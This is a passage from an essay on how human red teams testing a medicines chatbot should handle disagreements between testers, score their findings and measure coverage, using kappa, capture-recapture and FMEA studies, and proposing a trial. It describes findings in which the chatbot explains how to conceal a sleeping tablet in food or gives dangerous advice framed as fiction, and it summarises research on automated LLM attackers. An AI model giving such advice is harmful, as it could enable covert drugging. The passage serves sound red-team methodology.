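The two groups differed more about the longer term and how to reason about it. Both thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started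 from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

These are differences in threat models, and most remained after two months of well-organised discussion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also concludes that such disputes are mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morality. If so, more evidence could eventually help, but only if people agree that it is relevant and it arrives before someone needs to act.

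The comparison with red-teaming has limits. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the question was about the rest of the century, whereas the engineer and the pharmacist can rerun a prompt in a minute. The project also had no comparison group that discussed the subject less, so it can't show how much difference the eight weeks made. It does show that intelligent people can work hard, describe each other's views fairly well, and still not converge.

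Later evidence hasn't settled which side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. These results give neither group a good reason to defer to the other on the long-term risk.

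Collaborations between academic opponents have had more mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A red team could similarly ask under what conditions each threat model applies.

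Opponents can also write a document together without agreeing. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. Their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, identifies which of them expect radical transformation within a decade and which expect gradual change.

### From 16 disagreements to 6

The chatbot team has only until Friday. Each tester writes a sentence explaining their rating of each of the 16 disputed transcripts. In ten of these, the chatbot gives dangerous advice but calls it fiction or adds a disclaimer, and the testers have been making up their own rules for such cases. They add a line to the page: "Dangerous advice counts even in a story or with a disclaimer, if a reader could follow it." Then they separately classify all 40 transcripts again.

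| | Both call it a finding | Both reject it | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classification | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| After the new rule | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Agreement rises from 24 of 40 (60%) to 34 of 40 (85%). The rule counts seven of the ten disputed transcripts as findings and excludes three, which seems reasonable. But agreement would also have reached 85% if the rule had excluded all ten, so the organiser should check how the disputed transcripts were classified as well as how many were settled. The testers also wrote the rule while looking at these transcripts, so they should try it on ten new ones before relying on it.

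One of the six remaining disagreements is factual. It depends on whether a herbal product interacts with a blood thinner, and the manufacturer hasn't answered that question. Two are about values. The other three come from different threat models, and another hour of discussion on Thursday afternoon doesn't change anyone's mind.

At this point the team should stop trying to agree. If it reported only the 22 shared findings, the developer would not learn about the six disputed ones, which are 21% of the 28 transcripts that at least one tester considers a finding. The organiser can put a time limit on each dispute, as long as any dispute still unresolved when time runs out goes into the report.

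### A report entry with two judgements

In one of the six transcripts, a user who claims to be a carer asks how to hide a sleeping tablet in someone's food, and the chatbot explains how. This time the engineer worries about a person at home, and the pharmacist thinks the answer is mostly harmless.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The chatbot explained how to conceal the tablet. It did so in 8 of 10 repeats. |
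| Engineer's judgement | A serious finding. Someone could sedate a partner without their knowledge, and would need no technical skill. |
| Pharmacist's judgement | Not a finding. Families of people with dementia ask this at the counter, and a flat refusal could leave a patient without medicine. |
| What both accept | Both kinds of user exist, and neither tester knows how common each is. |
| Cause of the disagreement | Different threat models |
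| What would change their minds | The engineer: evidence that abusers don't use chatbots for this. The pharmacist: a report from a caseworker that they do. |
| Decision | Change before launch. The chatbot will stop explaining concealment, mention that some medicines come as liquids, and refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor. |
| Reason | Honest carers lose a few minutes, while a person drugged in secret may come to serious harm. |
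| Who decided | The head of clinical safety, who had read both judgements |
| Review | Three months after launch, using complaints and advice from a domestic-abuse charity |

The entry separates what the team observed from what it can't rule out. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this distinction with a die. If you know that one side has a star and three others might, your evidence supports a 1/6 probability of rolling a star, but the true probability could be as high as 4/6. A single figure would hide how much you don't know. Here the team knows that the chatbot gives the advice and has no evidence that anyone has misused that advice, but misuse remains plausible.

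The pharmacist's judgement stays in the entry even after the decision went against them. If carers complain three months later, the developer can see that someone predicted it and why. The entry should identify testers by role unless they agree to be named, because a junior tester may not want their name on a written disagreement with a senior colleague.

### Whether developers still get a priority

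A report that only prints conflicting judgements doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. If the team had submitted all 16 disputed transcripts unresolved, the developer would have had to do the red team's work. Under the new rule, 34 of the 40 need no special treatment, and the entries for the other six each give a decision, the reason for it and the name of whoever made it. The priority list can therefore be an ordinary ranked list of decisions, and anyone who wants to reopen one can find the dissent in its entry.

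The decision-maker often doesn't need to know who is right. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard causes harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the work needed to fix the hazard, with *H* and *C* measured in working days. The fix is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose the harm would be equivalent to losing 400 working days, and the engineer puts its probability at 5% and the pharmacist at 1%.

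| Cost of the fix | Probability above which it is worthwhile | Engineer (5%) | Pharmacist (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5% | Fix | Fix |
| 12 days | 3% | Fix | Don't fix |
| 40 days | 10% | Don't fix | Don't fix |

Only the 12-day fix requires someone to choose between their estimates. One sceptic in the AI risk project similarly argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Measuring an injury in working days is crude, and people with different values may not accept the same figure for *H*. In that case, the decision-maker can check whether the answer changes across the range of figures they would accept.

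A bigger risk than an unclear priority is that a manager will use any recorded disagreement as a reason to do nothing. The organiser can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that a disputed finding stays open until a named person signs a decision to fix it, investigate it or accept it. That person's team shouldn't be the one that would have to do the repair. There seems to be no study of whether developers fix more hazards, or fix them sooner, when red-team reports include dissent, so the argument for this format is that it keeps the evidence for later review. If the head of clinical safety makes a bad decision about the sleeping tablet, someone can find and change it only if the report includes the transcript.

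## Measuring whether coverage widened or framings fragmented

Once the developer has the report, the organiser may still wonder whether inviting the pharmacist was a good decision. The organiser can't tell from the length of the log, because a long log could mean that the team found more hazards or that two people described the same ones in different words. Arguments between testers don't prove that the collaboration failed, since they can be about a real hazard that only one tester recognises.

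To tell wider coverage from fragmented framings, the organiser needs several measures and has to collect some of them, such as members' individual framings, before the testers meet. The evidence on how well such measures work comes from automated attacks, disease registers, software inspections and hospital safety. None of it compares differently composed teams of people red-teaming AI.

### Six separate measures

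*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. It reports separately how many of six threat categories they cover, how severe they are, how many an expert audit rejects, how often they recur in repeated trials, and how much they differ from known attacks. A team of people with conflicting framings could use similar measures, but it should also measure whether its members agree and whether the developer uses their findings.

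| Measure | How the chatbot team would calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid hazards | Merge duplicates, repeat each test, and count the entries that independent assessors accept | Assessors who share one tester's framing may reject the other's hazards |
| Severity | Count the hazards at each level of harm | An average can hide one fatal error among many trivial ones |
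| False positives | Divide the entries that assessors reject by all entries | A team can score zero by logging only obvious failures |
| Overlap | Divide the hazards both testers found by those either found | Low overlap can come from different knowledge or from poor matching |
| Agreement on scope | Have both testers separately classify the same transcripts | Agreement rises if one tester simply gives in |
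| Findings acted upon | Count the valid hazards that the developer fixes, investigates or formally accepts within 90 days | A developer may fix whatever is cheapest |

Percentage agreement can overstate how consistently a team judges transcripts, because some agreement is expected by chance. In the earlier example, the testers first agreed on 24 of 40 transcripts, or 60%. If each had voted "finding" on half of the 16 disputed ones, each would have said "finding" 23 times and "not a finding" 17 times. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree on (23/40)² + (17/40)² = 51% of transcripts. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Here it would be (0.60 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.18, which is very poor. After the new rule on fiction and disclaimers, it would be 0.68 if the six remaining disputes were also split evenly.

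The main reason to follow findings after the exercise comes from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), which argues that red-teaming is merely performative unless organisations track issues, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes don't create new problems. The paper also accepts that an organisation needn't address every risk, so the developer should count signed decisions to accept a hazard separately from repairs. These counts depend on the developer's budget as well as the red team's work, so they are a poor way to compare teams that report to different developers.

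Coverage has widened if the mixed team finds more distinct valid hazards than a uniform team would have found in the same hours. Low agreement on scope, together with a hazard list that the developer can't use, suggests that framings have fragmented. Both can happen in the same week, so the organiser shouldn't combine the measures into a single score.

### Why success rates and raw counts aren't enough

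Attack success rate can rise while attacks become less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another in three runs and rewarded the attacker only for success. By the end, its first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the variety among its attacks on the same harmful request had fallen to 61–63% of the starting level.

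Tava measured variety by comparing numerical representations of the prompts, so the narrowing was in how the model attacked, not in which hazards it found. Variety increased at first in two of the runs, so a shorter experiment might have suggested the opposite. No run used a different reward, so the experiment can't show that rewarding success caused the narrowing. It does show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. A human tester paid a bonus for every successful attack would have a similar reason to repeat whatever works.

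Success rates are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while the second had generated only one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>). It would be hard to compare the success rates of an engineer who runs every prompt 50 times and a pharmacist who runs each one once for the same reason.

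Judging errors can also create differences. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail in half of all attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The observed attack success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly flags more failures in the first and misses more real failures in the second. An assessor who is quick to accept security findings and slow to accept clinical ones could distort a comparison between the engineer and the pharmacist in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues direct this criticism at comparisons, and accept that red-teaming can be useful just for showing that a failure exists.

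A more suitable statistic is "union coverage", which *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. For testers, this is the share of hazards that at least one of them finds. In the 100-hazard example, every tester finds 35%, so the two pairs have the same best and average scores. Their union coverage differs, at 64% for the engineer and the pharmacist and 51.5% for the two engineers. But calculating it requires a complete list of hazards, which a real red team doesn't have.

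A raw count of findings can't show whether coverage widened, because it depends on how finely people divide them. If a chatbot ignores liver disease when it recommends any of 12 painkillers, a pharmacist could log one hazard or 12. A count of the risk categories covered is too coarse, since a team could get the maximum score with one trivial finding in each category.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

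Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count. They tag and release some animals, then see how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists adapted the method by merging lists of patients instead of tagging, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains. According to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*, software researchers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

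Suppose tester A finds *n*<sub>A</sub> hazards, tester B finds *n*<sub>B</sub>, and *m* of these are the same. If B's findings are a fair sample of all *N* hazards, then A's share of B's findings (*m*/*n*<sub>B</sub>) should be about the same as A's share of the total (*n*<sub>A</sub>/*N*). Rearranging gives:

*N* = *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / *m*

The 100-hazard example shows what happens when the sample isn't fair:

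| | Engineer and pharmacist | Two engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards each tester finds | 35 | 35 |
| Hazards in common, on average | 6 | 18.5 |
| Estimated total | 35 × 35 / 6 = 204 | 35 × 35 / 18.5 = 66 |
| Hazards the pair finds | 64 | 51.5 |
| Coverage implied by the estimate | 31% | 78% |
| True coverage | 64% | 51.5% |

The mixed pair had found more than the two engineers, but an organiser who trusted these estimates would conclude that the engineers had nearly finished and the mixed pair had a long way to go.

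The covariance that determined how many hazards each pair missed also causes these errors. The average overlap is *N* × (0.35 × 0.35 + covariance), so the estimate equals the true total multiplied by 0.1225 / (0.1225 + covariance). This factor is 2.04 for the mixed pair, whose covariance is −0.0625, and 0.66 for the two engineers, whose covariance is +0.0625. The estimate is too high when testers are unlike, because they seldom find the same hazards, and too low when they are similar, because they find the same easy ones.

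This happens even though the testers in the example never influence each other. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for the method, which it applied to two lists of deaths. The lists must be independent, researchers must match entries between them correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing, and the population must not change. The engineer and the pharmacist violate the equal-chance condition, and a developer who updates the chatbot on Wednesday would violate the fixed-population condition.

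When testers' chances of finding a hazard differ between groups of hazards, researchers can estimate the size of each group separately. The engineer finds 30 security hazards, the pharmacist finds 5, and they share 3, which gives 30 × 5 / 3 = 50. The estimate for clinical hazards is also 50, so the total is correct. Two engineers could use the same method in principle, but they share only half a clinical hazard on average. In about 60% of such weeks they would share none, and the calculation would require dividing by zero. The engineer and pharmacist's total is also correct only because the example assumes that all hazards of one kind are equally hard for a given tester to find. A real team would also have to agree on the groups, and hidden text that changes a dose could count as either a security or a clinical hazard.

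The same error occurs with real lists. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three lists of breast cancer cases, from a tissue registry, clinical meetings and a screening programme. The meetings and the screening programme had fewer patients in common than chance would predict, and that pair of lists gave an estimate of 958 cases, compared with 814 and 766 for the other two pairs. When the researchers merged the meetings and screening lists and compared the result with the registry, the estimate was 803.

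They could detect the problem because they had a third list. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that nobody can test the assumptions directly with only two lists, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For software inspections, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reports that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because its assumptions don't fully hold. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The underestimation matches what the example predicts for similar testers. A mixed team could overestimate instead, so a correction based on ordinary inspections might make its estimate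 worse.

Conflicting framings also make it harder to decide which entries match. The engineer might log "role-play removes a safety warning" while the pharmacist logs "patient could combine two dangerous drugs", and the organiser might not realise that both entries describe the same failure. If the organiser misses three of the pair's six matches, the estimated total rises from 204 to 35 × 35 / 3 = 408. The combined list also appears to grow from 64 hazards to 67, though nobody has found anything new. Merging three pairs of entries that only look alike has the opposite effect and reduces the estimate to 136.

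An organiser with only two testers shouldn't present the estimate as a total. A larger team could have two people match the entries independently, then report a range based on several pairs of testers. The chatbot team's log has separate columns for cause and person at risk, which should make the matching easier.

### How much do similar teams differ?

Before attributing an unusual list to a team's mix of members, an organiser needs to know how much two lists would differ anyway. Shebl (2010) offers an estimate from hospital research in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, where two groups that were not designed to differ analysed the same process. In FMEA, a team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores the failures to decide which to address.

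The 14 participants worked in two London teaching hospitals and had the same guidelines. Shebl divided them into two groups of seven according to when they could meet, making sure each group had a senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. Both groups studied the use of the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, from the decision to start treatment to the decision to stop or continue. They had the same ground rules and facilitators, and met four times for 90 minutes.

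The two groups mapped the process similarly and each listed 50 potential failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl reports a 17% overlap out of 100 entries, a total that counts each shared failure twice. The shared failures make up 34% of each list, or about 20% of the 83 distinct failures. These figures are approximate because one group often described failures in more detail, and Shebl sometimes had to match one entry with several.

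Each group also agreed on scores from 1 to 10 for a failure's severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it. Multiplying the three gave a risk score between 1 and 1,000.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of risk scores | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Sum for all 50 failures | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| Sum for the 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

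One group gave the failure "giving the drug to the wrong patient" a score of 12, and the other gave it 168. No failure appeared in both groups' top five, so the hospital's priorities would have depended on which group it asked.

Comparing one mixed red team with one uniform team is therefore risky. If similar groups can disagree about two-thirds of their lists, a difference of that size doesn't show that diversity had any effect. However, two groups are too few to establish what is typical, and these weren't identical. The first included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its map. Some of the difference may therefore come from the mix of professions.

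Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the scoring procedure could change a team's priorities. They suggest that teams may do best to agree on scores through discussion, because members can then hear why their scores differ. Shebl's groups agreed on scores this way and still reached very different results. Such differences aren't always mistakes. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two institutions' radiotherapy ratings and found that the differences often reflected differences in how the institutions worked.

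### Comparing the lists with reported incidents

Two teams can also miss the same problem. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the antibiotic groups' results with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports. Neither of the two multidisciplinary groups had listed omitted doses, although together they had listed about 83 possible failures.

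The groups' scores didn't match the reports well. The groups gave most of the corresponding failures a severity between 5 and 7, but staff had recorded the actual incidents as causing minor harm or none. The groups also expected most of the failures to happen at least monthly, while the reports listed similar incidents as unlikely to recur. Shebl and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation for either severity or probability. But they report a coefficient of 0.77 for probability, which would be a strong correlation, so the comparison may have had too few cases to detect one.

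Incident reports are incomplete because staff have to notice a mistake and choose to report it. They also record the harm that occurred, whereas a safety team has to consider what could have occurred. The reports are therefore better evidence that the groups overlooked the risk of omitted doses than that they exaggerated severity. After launch, the chatbot's developer could likewise use complaints to check for hazards that neither tester found.

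Shebl and colleagues also criticise multiplying ratings to get risk scores. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, as does one scored 8, 3 and 8. If the severity of each increases by one point, the first score rises to 256 and the second only to 216. A red team can avoid this by reporting severity and likelihood separately.

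### A trial that could answer the question

Researchers need many teams and a fair comparison to find out whether diversity widens coverage or fragments a team. If they compared mixed pairs of one engineer and one pharmacist only with pairs of engineers, the mixed pairs might do better just because clinical knowledge is useful for testing a medicines chatbot. Half the uniform pairs should therefore be pairs of pharmacists, so that both conditions contain equal numbers from each profession.

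Candidates would first write down their threat models and test a practice chatbot with known hazards. The researchers would exclude people whose threat models didn't fit their intended group, such as a pharmacist who thinks mainly about fraud. They would randomly assign people with similar practice scores to mixed or uniform pairs, and randomly give half the pairs of each type a facilitated session. The other pairs would have an unstructured meeting of the same length, because otherwise any benefit of the facilitated session might come just from having time to talk.

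Every pair would have the same access and a 40-hour week:

1. Both testers search alone for two days and submit their logs.
2. Each separately classifies 20 standard transcripts as findings or non-findings.
3. The pair meets for two hours, with or without a facilitator.
4. Both testers search alone for two more days.
5. Each classifies 20 new transcripts of similar difficulty, and the pair submits one ranked list.

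This schedule measures coverage and agreement before and after the discussion. Comparing the final list with the individual logs would also show how many valid hazards each pair discarded.

The researchers would pool the entries from all the pairs, rewrite them in a standard format and merge duplicates. Assessors from both professions would then judge each hazard's validity and severity without knowing who had found it or how many pairs had. Because the assessors may have the same conflicting framings as the testers, the researchers could calculate coverage twice, first with only the hazards that all assessors accept and then with those that at least one accepts, to see whether the conclusion changes.

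The pooled list wouldn't include hazards that everyone missed. To check for these, the researchers could plant hazards in the chatbot, as the railway experimenters planted faults in their programs. Some should require security knowledge to find, some clinical knowledge, and some both. Since the researchers would know how many they had planted, they could also test how accurate capture–recapture is for each type of pair.

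To check whether the findings are usable, researchers could give each pair's ranked list to developers who took no part in the testing and have 20 working days for repairs. They would then count the valid hazards the developers fixed at each severity level.

The trial would take a lot of labor, but not an absurd amount. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² teams in each condition. If mixed pairs find 12.5 more hazards than uniform ones, as in the invented example, and the standard deviation between pairs is 15 hazards, the rule gives 16 × (15 / 12.5)² ≈ 23 pairs per condition. With 24 mixed and 24 uniform pairs, 96 people would work 3,840 hours, excluding judging, compared with 3,236 hours for Google's STAR exercise, including judging. Testing whether facilitation helps mixed pairs more than uniform ones would take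 about four times as many pairs to detect an effect of the same size.

The hypothesis predicts that mixed pairs will find more valid hazards in the first two days but agree less about the standard transcripts. Facilitation should raise agreement and lead mixed pairs to discard fewer valid hazards. But if facilitated mixed pairs find fewer new hazards in the second search than unfacilitated ones, the session has probably made the testers too similar.
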